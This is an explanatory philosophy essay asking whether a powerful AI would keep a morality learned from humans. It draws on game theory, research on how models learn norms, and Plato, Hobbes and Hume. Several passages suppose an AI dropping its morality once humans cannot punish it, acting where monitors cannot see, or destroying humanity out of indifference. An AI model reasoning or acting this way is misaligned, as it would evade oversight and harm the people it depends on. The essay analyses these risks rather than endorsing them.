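# Morality based on reciprocity, and whether an AI that no longer needs humans would keep it

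## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Reciprocity means helping or sparing others on condition that they, or people who hear of it, do the same in return. Many thinkers have treated it as the foundation of morality. On their account, people refrain from theft and violence because they live in mutual vulnerability, meaning that each can seriously harm the other, and because each gains from working with the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1988 that people accept morality because they are "vulnerable to the depredations of others" and because everyone can benefit from cooperation. Contractarianism, a view held by philosophers from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, builds a moral theory on these two motives. It holds that moral rules are those self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage.

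The reciprocity account of morality explains why rough equals restrain themselves, but it gives no reason for restraint to a being that has nothing to fear or gain from others. Human tyrants have only come close to that position, since they still depend on other people's labor and can be attacked while they sleep. A sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence might be the first to reach it fully.

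### The argument

The worry runs as follows.

1. Human morality rests on mutual need: people keep moral rules because others can help them and hurt them.
2. Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, learn their morality from text that humans wrote.
3. A powerful enough AI would not need humans, who could neither help it nor harm it.
4. So a powerful enough AI would drop the morality it learned.

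The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Someone could accept that fear of retaliation produced the rule against killing and still hold that most people who keep the rule today never think about retaliation. Step 4 requires the further assumption that a rule which arose from need lasts only as long as the need does, in humans and in anything that learns from them. This assumption is easy to miss because "rests on" in premise 1 can mean either "came from" or "is still held up by", and the argument works only with the second meaning.

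The oldest objections are to Premise 1. Ancient codes demanded help for people who could never repay it, and Kant derived duties from respect for persons, without appealing to advantage. Critics of contractarianism point to people with severe disabilities, who may have nothing to trade and no way to threaten anyone. Most of us still think we owe them a great deal. Research on how concern for others evolved, studies of powerful people, and experiments in which people divide money with strangers who cannot respond also bear on this premise.

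The dispute over premise 2 is about what a model learns from human text. It might learn "do not cheat", or it might learn "do not cheat people who can punish you for it". Researchers have tried to find out which by having language models play games against different kinds of partners.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* challenges premise 3 by arguing that humans fail to trade with ants mainly because they can hardly communicate with them. Ants could do plenty of useful work if humans could ask them to, and humans and AI systems can talk to each other. It concedes that humans may at some point have no ability that AI systems lack. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is more pessimistic. It argues that groups of AIs might at first benefit from including humans for variety, but that once AIs are superior in possibly every cognitive respect, a mixed group would resemble a jury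 of adults and toddlers.

Two further debates concern the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether learning where a moral belief came from gives anyone a reason to abandon it. The other debate is whether an AI that had dropped its morality might still leave humans alone because it had no reason to bother them. *But why would the AI kill us* rejects that hope, arguing that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth.

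### How need produces restraint, and when it stops

The standard model of premise 1 is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. In the version below, A and B choose without consulting each other, and each cell lists A's points first.

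| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A should defect either way, and so should B, and they finish with 1 point each when they could have had 3 if both had cooperated. The payoffs also show how much the players have to offer one another. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 or 2 points and raises the other's by 3 or 4.

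A one-shot game is played once, with a partner the player will not meet again. Neither player can repay or punish the other's move, so self-interested players have no reason to cooperate. In a repeated game, the same partners play many times, so later rounds can reward or punish earlier ones. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for the chance that a next round takes place or for the player's patience, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Suppose B cooperates until A defects once, then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this policy GRIM, and John Nash described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

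If A cooperates throughout, A's total is

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

If A defects now, A collects 5 once. After that B defects for ever, and the best A can do is defect as well, for 1 point a round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and therefore

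*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player with *w* = 0.9 would earn 30 points by cooperating and 14 by defecting, so the player cooperates. With *w* = 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, so the player defects. Game theorists call this weight the shadow of the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have used it to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

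Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. The threshold also doesn't apply if both players know which round is the last. They would then defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Suppose B can no longer punish A, because B has no means of withdrawing and must cooperate whatever A does. A gets 5 in every round by defecting, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*), against 3/(1 − *w*) for cooperating. The first total is larger for every *w*, so no amount of patience restores cooperation. Patience makes things worse for B. A's advantage from defecting is 2/(1 − *w*), or 4 points at *w* = 0.5, 20 at *w* = 0.9 and 200 at *w* = 0.99.

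This can happen even if B is not completely helpless. Suppose that after a defection B can still limit A to *v* points a round. The threshold then becomes 2/(5 − *v*), which is 0.5 when *v* is 1, about 0.67 when *v* is 2, and 0.8 when *v* is 2.5. At *v* = 3 it reaches 1, and nobody who discounts the future even slightly will cooperate. B's power to hurt A can sustain cooperation only if it keeps A below the 3 points a round that A would have earned by cooperating. If it can't, B is in the same position as a party that cannot hurt A at all.

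### Three ways of not needing others

The game bundles together things that come apart outside it. When B defects in return, B withdraws help and inflicts a loss in a single move, and B always knows what A did. So when people say that an agent is beyond the reach of reciprocity, they may have any of these conditions in mind:

- **Others cannot help it.** The agent gains nothing from their cooperation.
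- **Others cannot harm it.** They have no way to make it worse off, whatever it does to them.
- **Others cannot find out what it did.** They could reward or punish it, but do not know that they have cause to.

Needing no help from others, being safe from them, and being able to break rules undetected are separate conditions. A hermit with plenty of food needs no help from the neighbours, but they can still burn the house down. A country that no army can threaten may depend on imported grain. An embezzler whom nobody suspects still lives among people who could promote her or jail her. Contractarians appeal to a motive that matches each condition, namely gain, fear and reputation. On reputation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anyone who wants the benefits of cooperation has reason to care about being known as someone who keeps the rules.

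The conditions also affect the arithmetic differently. Suppose that B can punish, as in the original game, but notices a defection only with probability *q*. A single defection now gains A 2 points at once and, with probability *q*, loses A 2 points in every later round. Cooperation survives if *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.5 when B notices every defection, about 0.67 when B notices half, and about 0.91 when B notices one in ten. So a patient agent will still cooperate under poor surveillance if there is a real chance of discovery and the punishment hurts, but even perfect surveillance will not deter defection if the punishment has no force.

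Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates the conditions in a formal model of bargaining between humans and AI. The model treats help and harm as two kinds of leverage that add together. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will leave humans better off than they were before AI only if the fraction of its output that depends on human help, plus the fraction it could lose to humans in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources humans need to reach their pre-AI level of welfare. Suppose humans need 20 per cent of all resources. If 15 per cent of the AI's output depends on human help and it could lose another 10 per cent in a conflict, the total is enough, but neither amount is enough alone. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI grows more capable, and defends this assumption but does not derive it.

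Detection is a separate part of the model and affects which AI systems spread. Suppose a well-behaved system leaves humans a tenth of its resources, while a greedy one leaves them nothing but forfeits half of what it has when monitors catch it. If systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the greedy kind outgrows the well-behaved kind whenever monitors catch it less than one time in five. This can happen long before any AI is independent of humans, because a system that relies on people for electricity and chips can still act unobserved.

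### Two ways of keeping a rule, and how models come by theirs

Instrumental rule-following means keeping a rule because, and only as long as, doing so benefits the follower. Player A above follows the rule instrumentally, since it cooperates at *w* = 0.9 but would defect at *w* = 0.2.

An internalized norm is a rule an agent treats as a reason in itself and keeps even when breaking it would go unpunished. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, which includes norms of this kind. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical acts because Claude has "internalized good values", and not merely because Anthropic approves of avoiding them.

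An agent that has internalized a rule and one that follows it only instrumentally can behave the same way as long as others can help, harm and observe them. Tests for internalization therefore look at cases where breaking the rule would have no bad consequences for the agent. Step 4 relies on the unstated assumption that whatever a model learns from humans will be instrumental.

A language model acquires its norms in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of human writing to predict how a piece of text continues. Predicting well requires some model of what people want and how they judge one another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a system that can simulate many characters, real and fictional. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models, some with pretraining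 only and some with further training. It found that the internal patterns that distinguish moral concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty emerge in pretraining, and that later training selectively alters them. In post-training, developers shape the model's conduct, usually by having it imitate example answers and then by rewarding the kinds of answer people prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* describes this as refining one of the many characters, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. The examples seem to matter more than the rewards, at least for opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration, and found that the examples largely fixed those stances, often very early, and that standard preference training rarely changed them afterwards.

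This process doesn't resemble the history in premise 1, since no model had to placate a stronger neighbour or earn a trading partner's trust. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) makes the related point that a model encounters countless social exchanges in pretraining but takes part in none. This could be reassuring, because a model that learned to reciprocate without needing others might keep doing so when it doesn't need them. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the opposite reading. Human writing is full of courtesy and self-sacrifice, but it also records how people behave when power is unequal, resources are scarce or there is conflict. A model that has learned all these behaviours may become coercive in similar circumstances.

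Later training can weaken a value that earlier training instilled. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a small Llama model that had received extra training on texts about compassion and gave it ordinary post-training. Training for general helpfulness weakened the compassion much more than training on computer code did, with a gap of 32 percentage points on English test questions about animals. Developers have been lengthening post-training, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* leaves open whether more of it will give models goals of their own and make them less like the human characters they started from.

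## Plato's invisible ring and the ancient duty to help those who cannot repay

In Book II of the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato has his brother Glaucon argue that people are moral only while they have to be. The book opens with Glaucon complaining that Socrates has silenced the rhetorician Thrasymachus without really persuading anyone that justice is better than injustice. Justice here covers most of what people now call morality towards others, such as keeping one's word and not stealing or killing. Glaucon doesn't accept the case against justice, but he has heard it from many people and has never heard a satisfactory answer, so he puts it as strongly as he can and asks Socrates to refute it.

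### Glaucon's challenge

Glaucon starts by sorting good things by why people want them. People want harmless pleasures for their own sake, and knowledge, sight and health both for their own sake and for the results. Exercise, medical treatment and earning a living are disagreeable, and people put up with them only for the results. Socrates places justice with health. Glaucon replies that most people place it with medical treatment, as a nuisance worth bearing for the rewards and the reputation. If they are right, all justice is instrumental rule-following.

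Glaucon then explains the origin of justice. He says that doing wrong is naturally good for the wrongdoer and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and can't do wrong without also suffering it, agree to give up both. The prisoner's dilemma set out earlier has similar payoffs, since a player who exploits a cooperating partner gains 2 points over mutual cooperation while the partner loses 3. Glaucon therefore sees justice as a compromise between the best position, doing wrong without punishment, and the worst, suffering wrong without being able to retaliate. He adds that anyone strong enough to refuse the agreement would be mad to accept it.

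Glaucon uses the story of the ring to argue that people keep the agreement unwillingly. Gyges was a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, in what is now western Turkey. After an earthquake split the ground, he climbed down and found a corpse wearing a gold ring inside a hollow bronze horse. When he turned the ring's setting inwards, he became invisible. He got himself sent to court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He says both men would steal from the market and kill whom they liked, and nobody could tell them apart by their actions. If somebody owned the ring and never used it, people would privately think him an idiot but praise him in public, because each of them is afraid of being robbed.

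Plato didn't invent this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, the sophist Antiphon argued in *On Truth* that nobody has good reason to obey the city's laws when they can break them undetected.

The story contains two claims. The first is that everyone would cheat. A story can't support that, because its author decides what the characters do, but economists and psychologists have since tried to find out whether it's true. The second is that the cheat would be right to do it, in the sense of living a better life. That could be true even if most people with a ring never used it.

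The ring's power is also limited. It hides Gyges, but he still has to eat, and a spear thrown at random could still kill him. Glaucon's account of the original agreement concerns a different advantage, that of a person whom others can identify but can't punish. Gyges needs invisibility to reach the throne, but as king he gains this second advantage and can do a good deal of harm openly.

To compare the two lives fairly, Glaucon separates justice from its rewards. If a just man is known to be just, he will receive honours and gifts, and nobody can tell whether he loves justice or the gifts. So the just man must have the worst possible reputation until he dies, and the unjust man must be so skilled that everyone thinks him a model citizen. In Glaucon's account, people whip the just man, rack him, burn out his eyes and finally impale him, while the unjust man holds office, marries into whatever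 family he likes, gets rich, and can afford splendid sacrifices to the gods. Socrates has to show that the just man is still better off. This is a harder test than the ring, which only let a man escape punishment for injustice, because here the just man is also tortured and killed.

Glaucon's brother Adeimantus then complains about how adults teach justice. Parents and tutors recommend it for the good reputation it brings, and poets add rewards from the gods, including an afterlife of eternal drunkenness. The poets also say that sacrifices and prayers can change the gods' minds. Adeimantus argues that a clever young man will conclude that he should do wrong and spend some of the profits on sacrifices. Later in Plato's *Republic*, he asks for an account of what justice does inside the soul, where neither people nor gods can see it.

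### Callicles and the right of the strong

Callicles, the Athenian aristocrat who argues with Socrates in Plato's *Gorgias*, thinks a strong man is entitled to take what he wants and should do so openly. He would have no use for a ring that made him invisible, unlike Glaucon's wrongdoer, who hides because he knows that others would condemn him.

The *Callicles and Thrasymachus* entry breaks Callicles' argument into steps. He claims that we can learn what is naturally just by observing nature where moral conventions don't apply, that is, among animals and between states. There the strong dominate the weak and take more, so he concludes that it is naturally just for them to do so and that they owe the weak nothing. He says the weak majority invented ordinary morality to protect themselves. In his speech on nature and justice, he compares educating gifted children to taming young lions, and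 looks forward to a man with enough force to break loose.

Socrates points out that the majority are evidently stronger than the gifted few, since they hold them down. Callicles' examples of the Persian kings Xerxes invading Greece and Darius invading Scythia don't help him either, because both invasions failed. These are fair points against an Athenian politician, whom a large enough crowd could overpower, but they wouldn't work against someone no crowd could overpower, which is the case that matters here.

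Socrates' other replies don't depend on who would win a fight. He says Callicles has misread nature, since friendship and order hold heaven and earth together. A modern reader is more likely to object to Callicles' first step because, as David Hume later famously argued, facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what ought to happen. Socrates finishes by attacking the claim that pleasure is the good. Fools and cowards enjoy themselves as much as brave and intelligent people do, so if pleasure makes a person good, they are just as good. This conclusion embarrasses Callicles because he admires courage and intelligence, but it wouldn't embarrass an opponent who admired nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument leaves open whether someone could restate Callicles' attack on conventional justice, and his theory of natural justice, without his commitments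 to pleasure and these virtues.

### Plato's reply and the gap in it

In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that even a gang of thieves must treat one another justly to get anything done. This is a good argument for reciprocity, but it gives the thieves no reason to treat their victims justly. Socrates needs a stronger argument to answer Glaucon, and his reply takes up most of the remaining nine books.

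Plato's case for justice rests on a theory of the soul. Socrates reasons that because a thirsty person can refuse to drink, one part of him must want the water and another must forbid it. He divides the soul into reason, appetite, and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. A person is just when each part does its own work, with reason in charge and spirit helping it control appetite. In the Internet Classics Archive translation of Book IV, Socrates calls injustice a revolt of one part against the whole and compares it to disease. He argues that if no amount of food, drink, money or power makes life worth living once the body is ruined, the same must be true of the soul, which matters more. The ring can't protect its wearer from this kind of harm, because he does it to himself. Socrates therefore concludes in Book X of Plato's *Republic* that the soul ought to do justice with or without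 the ring.

In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs accused Plato of changing the subject. Penner sets out the charge in steps in *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'*. Socrates argues that people with well-ordered souls are happier than people with disordered ones, whatever the latter get away with. He infers that the just are happier than the unjust, and then that Glaucon's successful criminal is worse off than an honest man. But the first inference works only if "just" means "having a well-ordered soul", and the second only if it means "not stealing or killing", which is what Glaucon asked about.

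To connect the two meanings, Plato needs to show that people with well-ordered souls also behave justly towards others. (He doesn't need the converse, since some people do the right thing for bad reasons.) In a short exchange, Socrates asks whether a man with a well-ordered soul would embezzle a deposit of gold, steal, betray his friends or break an oath, and Glaucon answers that he never would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* suggests treating this as a bold empirical hypothesis that would take many psychologists to test. According to the entry, Plato doesn't even hint at support for the further claim that the well-ordered person actively helps others where justice requires it. An all-powerful man with a well-ordered soul might therefore refrain from stealing from his neighbours but still let them starve.

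He might also do worse. An introduction to the *Republic* on LibreTexts raises the case of a harmonious psychopath, who firmly controls his appetites with reason and has reasoned that he ought to kill and eat people. Plato can answer that justice requires both harmony and being right about what is good, and this man is wrong about what is good. That answer assumes there are moral truths for reason to get right, which Plato's characters all believe but he never argues for.

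Penner defends Plato by arguing that Socrates and Glaucon were talking about the same thing when they discussed justice. Greeks who called epilepsy the Sacred Disease and blamed it on spirits were still talking about epilepsy. Likewise, Glaucon wanted to know what justice really is, even if the answer would surprise him. If Plato is right about what justice is, this argument clears him of playing on two meanings of the word. But on Penner's reading, Plato's justice is a self-interested state of mind and "not at all moral", so someone would still have to show that a happy person with absolute power leaves the powerless alone.

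Plato offers two ways to show it. The first relies on knowledge: philosophers who understand the good will want to reproduce its order in the world around them. But Socrates says eight times that the philosophers of his ideal city will have to be compelled to govern it. The second relies on upbringing. Children raised on the right stories and music come to love what is fine and hate what is shameful before they can understand why, and good training can dye these attitudes into the soul so deeply that nothing washes them out. *Minding the Gap* (2005) discusses an article by the philosopher Eric Brown that tries to supply the missing link, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites it in support of the appeal to upbringing. That appeal seems the more promising of the two because it describes an internalized norm and doesn't require the ring's owner to be a philosopher, though it makes his conduct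 depend on who trained him and how well.

After arguing that justice benefits the just person even in secret, Socrates asks Glaucon in Book X to withdraw an assumption he had granted for the sake of argument, that the gods might not know who is just. Socrates now says that they do know, and that they reward the just in this life and after death. He insists that his case for justice was complete without these rewards.

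### Help for those who cannot repay

Glaucon put to Socrates the view that nobody would be just without getting something in return. Several ancient traditions taught people to be just even when no other person would repay them, but most also promised that good and bad acts would be repaid in some other way. People who believe in an all-seeing, all-powerful god are never in the position of Gyges, because they can't hide wrongdoing from that god or escape punishment by force. Karma works similarly, since it brings suffering on wrongdoers without anyone having to catch them. A duty that rests wholly on such a promise is still a form of reciprocity, with a partner nobody can escape. One way to test how much a duty depends on the promise is to remove the promise and see what reason for helping remains.

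Mozi, who taught in China in the fifth century BC, asked people to care impartially, regarding other families and states as they regard their own, so that the strong would stop oppressing the weak. Many of his arguments depend on returns, which makes them weak when someone expects no reward or punishment. He argued that people who love others will be loved in return, and that a soldier leaving for war would sooner trust his family to a man who cares impartially than to one who favours his own. He also argued that Heaven rewards impartial care and punishes its absence. A man who offends the head of his family can flee to the neighbours, but he cannot hide from Heaven, even in a forest or lonely valley. Without these returns, Mozi is left with his general standard that actions are right when they benefit the world as a whole. That standard condemns a ruler who robs the helpless, but it isn't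 clear why a ruler beyond punishment would adopt it.

In Luke 14:12–14, Jesus tells a host not to invite friends, relatives or rich neighbours, since they may invite him back, but to invite the poor, the crippled, the lame and the blind. Because they cannot repay him, he will be repaid at the resurrection. This promise is the only reason the passage gives for inviting them.

Luke 6:32–35 holds up much better. Jesus asks what credit people deserve for loving those who love them, or for lending to those who will lend in return, when sinners do the same. He tells his listeners to love their enemies and lend without expecting anything back. He promises a great reward, but he also gives them the example of God, who is kind to the ungrateful and the wicked. The God of Luke needs nothing from anyone and has nothing to fear. In the next verse, Jesus tells his listeners to be merciful as their Father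 is, and a person could want to be like that without wanting the reward.

In Islam almsgiving is a religious duty, and the Qur'an (9:60) lists who may receive the money, including the poor, debtors, slaves seeking freedom and stranded travellers. Sura 76 praises people who feed the needy, the orphan and the captive and tell them, "we want no reward or thanks from you." But these givers also say they fear the day of judgment, and God gives them a garden and silk. Another verse (2:271) recommends giving in secret, so that neighbours cannot admire the giver and God is the only witness. Sura 70 gives a different kind of reason for almsgiving, describing the wealth of good people as containing a recognized right that belongs to the beggar and the destitute. If part of the money is already theirs, keeping it wrongs them whether or not anybody is watching.

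The Hebrew Bible describes a situation close to that of Gyges' ring in Leviticus 19:14, which forbids cursing the deaf, who can't hear it, and putting an obstacle in front of the blind, who can't see who left it there. The verse then tells the reader to fear God, presumably because God can hear and see these acts. In Exodus, God threatens to kill anyone who mistreats a widow or an orphan. For treating strangers well, though, the usual reason is that the Israelites were once strangers in Egypt, and Exodus 23:9 adds that they know how a stranger feels. This reason doesn't depend on a reward, but it still appeals to past vulnerability, much as modern philosophers of dependency remind their readers that everyone began as a baby. A being that had never been weak might find it easy to ignore. However, these laws addressed generations who had never seen Egypt and knew about it only because others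 had told them.

Śāntideva, an Indian Buddhist monk of about the eighth century, threatens the selfish with hell in his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for those who vow to free all beings from suffering. But his central argument, in the eighth chapter, does not depend on that threat. He argues that other people dislike pain as much as he does, so nothing about him justifies protecting only himself. He adds that there is no lasting self, so pains have no owners and should be prevented simply because they are painful. Someone who internalized this would help others without wanting karmic benefit, just as people feed themselves without expecting a reward. The reasoning applies even if the helper is invulnerable, though critics find it hard to make sense of a pain that belongs to nobody, and most people outside Buddhism would reject the premise about the self.

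Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, hardly appeals to reward at all. In the Wabash Center's *The Child in the Well (2a6)*, he claims that all people have a heart that can't bear the suffering of others. He asks the reader to picture an infant about to fall into a well, and says anyone who saw it would feel alarm. He then rules out self-interested explanations: the onlooker isn't hoping for favour with the parents or praise from the neighbours, and isn't merely annoyed by the sound of crying. The list would have interested Glaucon, since it covers gain, reputation and even the onlooker's own comfort.

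Mencius claims only that everyone would feel alarm, not that everyone would run to the well. He calls the feeling a sprout, which grows only if a person tends it. Elsewhere he talks to a king who spared an ox on its way to sacrifice because he couldn't bear its terror, and ordered a sheep killed instead. Mencius explains that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. The same king was letting his subjects go hungry. He felt real compassion for an animal that could never repay him, but he had enough power that his compassion reached only what he happened to see. Mencius advises him to extend it further.

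Mencius, too, sometimes appeals to incentives. In the Chinese Text Project's *Liang Hui Wang I*, another king asks how he can profit his state, and Mencius tells him to talk about benevolence and righteousness instead. He then gives the king a self-interested reason to do so, warning that where everyone puts profit first, ministers murder their rulers.

### Two kinds of ethics in one body of text

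These passages are poor evidence of how people behaved. Lawgivers seldom forbid what nobody does, so some people had presumably been tripping the blind. The passages do count against the claim that human morality rests on mutual need, if that means morality as people have written it down. Authors in China, India and the Middle East, who all lived among neighbours who could help or hurt them, described goodness partly by contrasting it with a fair exchange.

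A language model learns from this record, which also includes Callicles. To predict the next line of the *Gorgias*, it has to be able to continue his speeches as well as those of Socrates. It can then produce either voice, and the process that Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe as refining one character out of many will favour one of them.

Even the passages that urge generosity can teach two different lessons. From Luke's advice to the host, a reader might learn to feed people who cannot repay, or to feed them because God will repay. Both rules lead a reader who believes in God to invite the same guests, but only the first gives a reader who expects no resurrection a reason to invite them. Similarly, we can tell which rule a model has learned only by seeing how it acts when nobody will repay or punish it.

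Human writing also describes beings that humans cannot hurt, but accounts differ on how these beings treat us. In Plato's Republic, Adeimantus cites poets whose gods take bribes, while the God of Deuteronomy 10:17–19 takes no bribes and loves the stranger.

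## Hobbes, Hume and Kant on what the strong owe the weak, 1651–1785

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), tried to show that even completely selfish people have good reason to keep the peace. He had just lived through the English civil wars, and he starts from how easily people can kill one another. In chapter 13 he grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but says this hardly matters because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body, and his evidence is that everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom.

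This equality makes people dangerous to each other. Two men who want the same field each have some hope of getting it. Each knows that the other may attack, so the safest course is to attack first and keep subduing people until nobody left could threaten him. Without a government, the result is a war of everyone against everyone, in which nobody bothers to plant or build and no act counts as unjust. Hobbes asks readers who find this too gloomy why they lock their doors at night in a country that has laws and officers. People get out of the war because they fear death and want a comfortable life, and they can use reason to work out terms on which they could agree to stop fighting, which Hobbes calls laws of nature.

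In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a law of nature as a rule of reason that forbids a man to do what would destroy his own life. His laws are therefore advice about survival, and they apply only where survival is at risk. He argues that people should seek peace because nobody, "how strong or wise soever he be", can otherwise expect to live out his natural span. They should also give up their right to take whatever they like, if others do the same.

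The ninth law, that everyone should treat others as his natural equals, shows the dependence most clearly. Hobbes says that if people are equal, they should admit it, and if they aren't, they should still be treated as equals because they think they are and won't make peace on any other terms. This second argument gives a strong man a good reason to treat others as equals only if he needs peace with them.

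### The Foole and the man of irresistible power

In chapter 15 of the same edition, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes adds the law that people must keep their covenants. He then brings in an objector, the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) traces the line to a psalm about a fool who says there is no God. Hobbes's Foole also denies God, so threats of divine punishment won't move him.

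The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it. He is thinking in particular of a gain so large that the winner can afterwards ignore both insults and "the power of other men". His example is a man who seizes a kingdom, as Gyges did with his ring. The question is awkward for Hobbes because he has said that all voluntary acts aim at some good to the person acting. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* describes the line between the Foole's views and Hobbes's own as very fine.

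Hobbes limits the question to cases where the other party has already performed or some power can enforce the bargain, because nobody has to keep a promise without assurance that the other side will keep theirs. He argues that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a bad gamble is still bad if it happens to succeed. He also argues that nobody can defend himself without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join a society, or stay in one, only if its members misjudge him, and he can't plan his life around other people's mistakes. If they throw him out, he dies. Hobbes gives much the same answer about seizing a kingdom by rebellion. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

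Hobbes's reply to the Foole amounts to saying that even a small chance of discovery should deter ordinary people from breaking agreements, because losing all their allies would be catastrophic. But the threat of expulsion, like punishment in the repeated game, works only if discovery is possible and the penalty hurts. The reply therefore fails for a Foole who can be certain of secrecy or can live safely without allies.

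In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", Hobbes argues that people set up governments by consent because none of them could rule the rest by force. He accepts that a man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes bases God's right to make people suffer on the same point. The right comes from God's power, not from his having created people or from their sins. Hobbes's example is Job, who had done nothing wrong. God answered him by appealing to his own power, asking where Job was when he laid the foundations of the earth.

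Pride is the other motive in Hobbes that could restrain such a man. Hobbes says that fear of the consequences can hold people to their word, and so can pride in appearing not to need to break it. He calls this pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power. Still, he thinks that being too proud to owe his comfort to fraud makes a man just, rather than merely guiltless. This pride is close to an internalized norm, and great power needn't weaken it, since a man who can get what he wants without cheating can most easily keep it. But Hobbes offers no argument that would instill it in someone who lacks it.

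### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asked when justice would be useless. By justice he meant mainly respect for property and promises. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, nobody would need to divide it up, just as nobody now owns the air. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, fences between fields would be pointless. At the other extreme, survivors of a shipwreck may grab anything that will keep them afloat, whoever owns it, and a good man who falls among bandits may arm himself with any sword he can find. Justice is useful only between these extremes, when goods are limited but sufficient and people are partly selfish. Hume concluded that the obligation to be just depends on these conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice.

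Hume had given scarcity and limited generosity as conditions for justice in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Enquiry* adds rough equality of power. Hume imagines a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that its members "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing except by our permission, would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and would have only our compassion to protect them.

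Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. The superiority of Europeans over Native Americans, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and made Europeans throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that the Europeans were wrong about the gap in power, and so had committed injustice as well as cruelty. Hume doesn't explain further. But if the wrong lay in underrating people who could still fight back, his theory implies that the more completely the conquerors crushed them, the less unjust any later robbery would be. Hume also mentions women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He says women usually manage to charm their way into a share of society's rights, which again makes their rights depend on having some power over men.

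A few paragraphs later he considers beings who need nobody, each able to survive and reproduce alone. Such a "solitary" being, he says, would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, and would always put itself first. But Hume has assumed that this being loves only itself. The masters of his weak creatures are also beyond retaliation, and he expects them to be kind because he gives them ordinary human feelings. So for Hume, how the powerful treat the powerless depends on what the powerful happen to feel.

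Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, thinks the creatures lose a lot by being owed kindness instead of justice. People can feel Hume's humanity towards anyone, but they mostly act on it for those close to them, and Hume doesn't think them vicious for that. The strong also decide which of the creatures' interests count, and they owe nothing that conflicts with their own interests. Even sincere kindness can override what the weak want. Zagorac describes a case from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a people whose planet is about to become uninhabitable. The people understand the danger and refuse to leave, but the travellers move them anyway, for their own good. Zagorac also reports Brian Barry's observation that humans could be the weak creatures if they met a species with sufficiently advanced technology.

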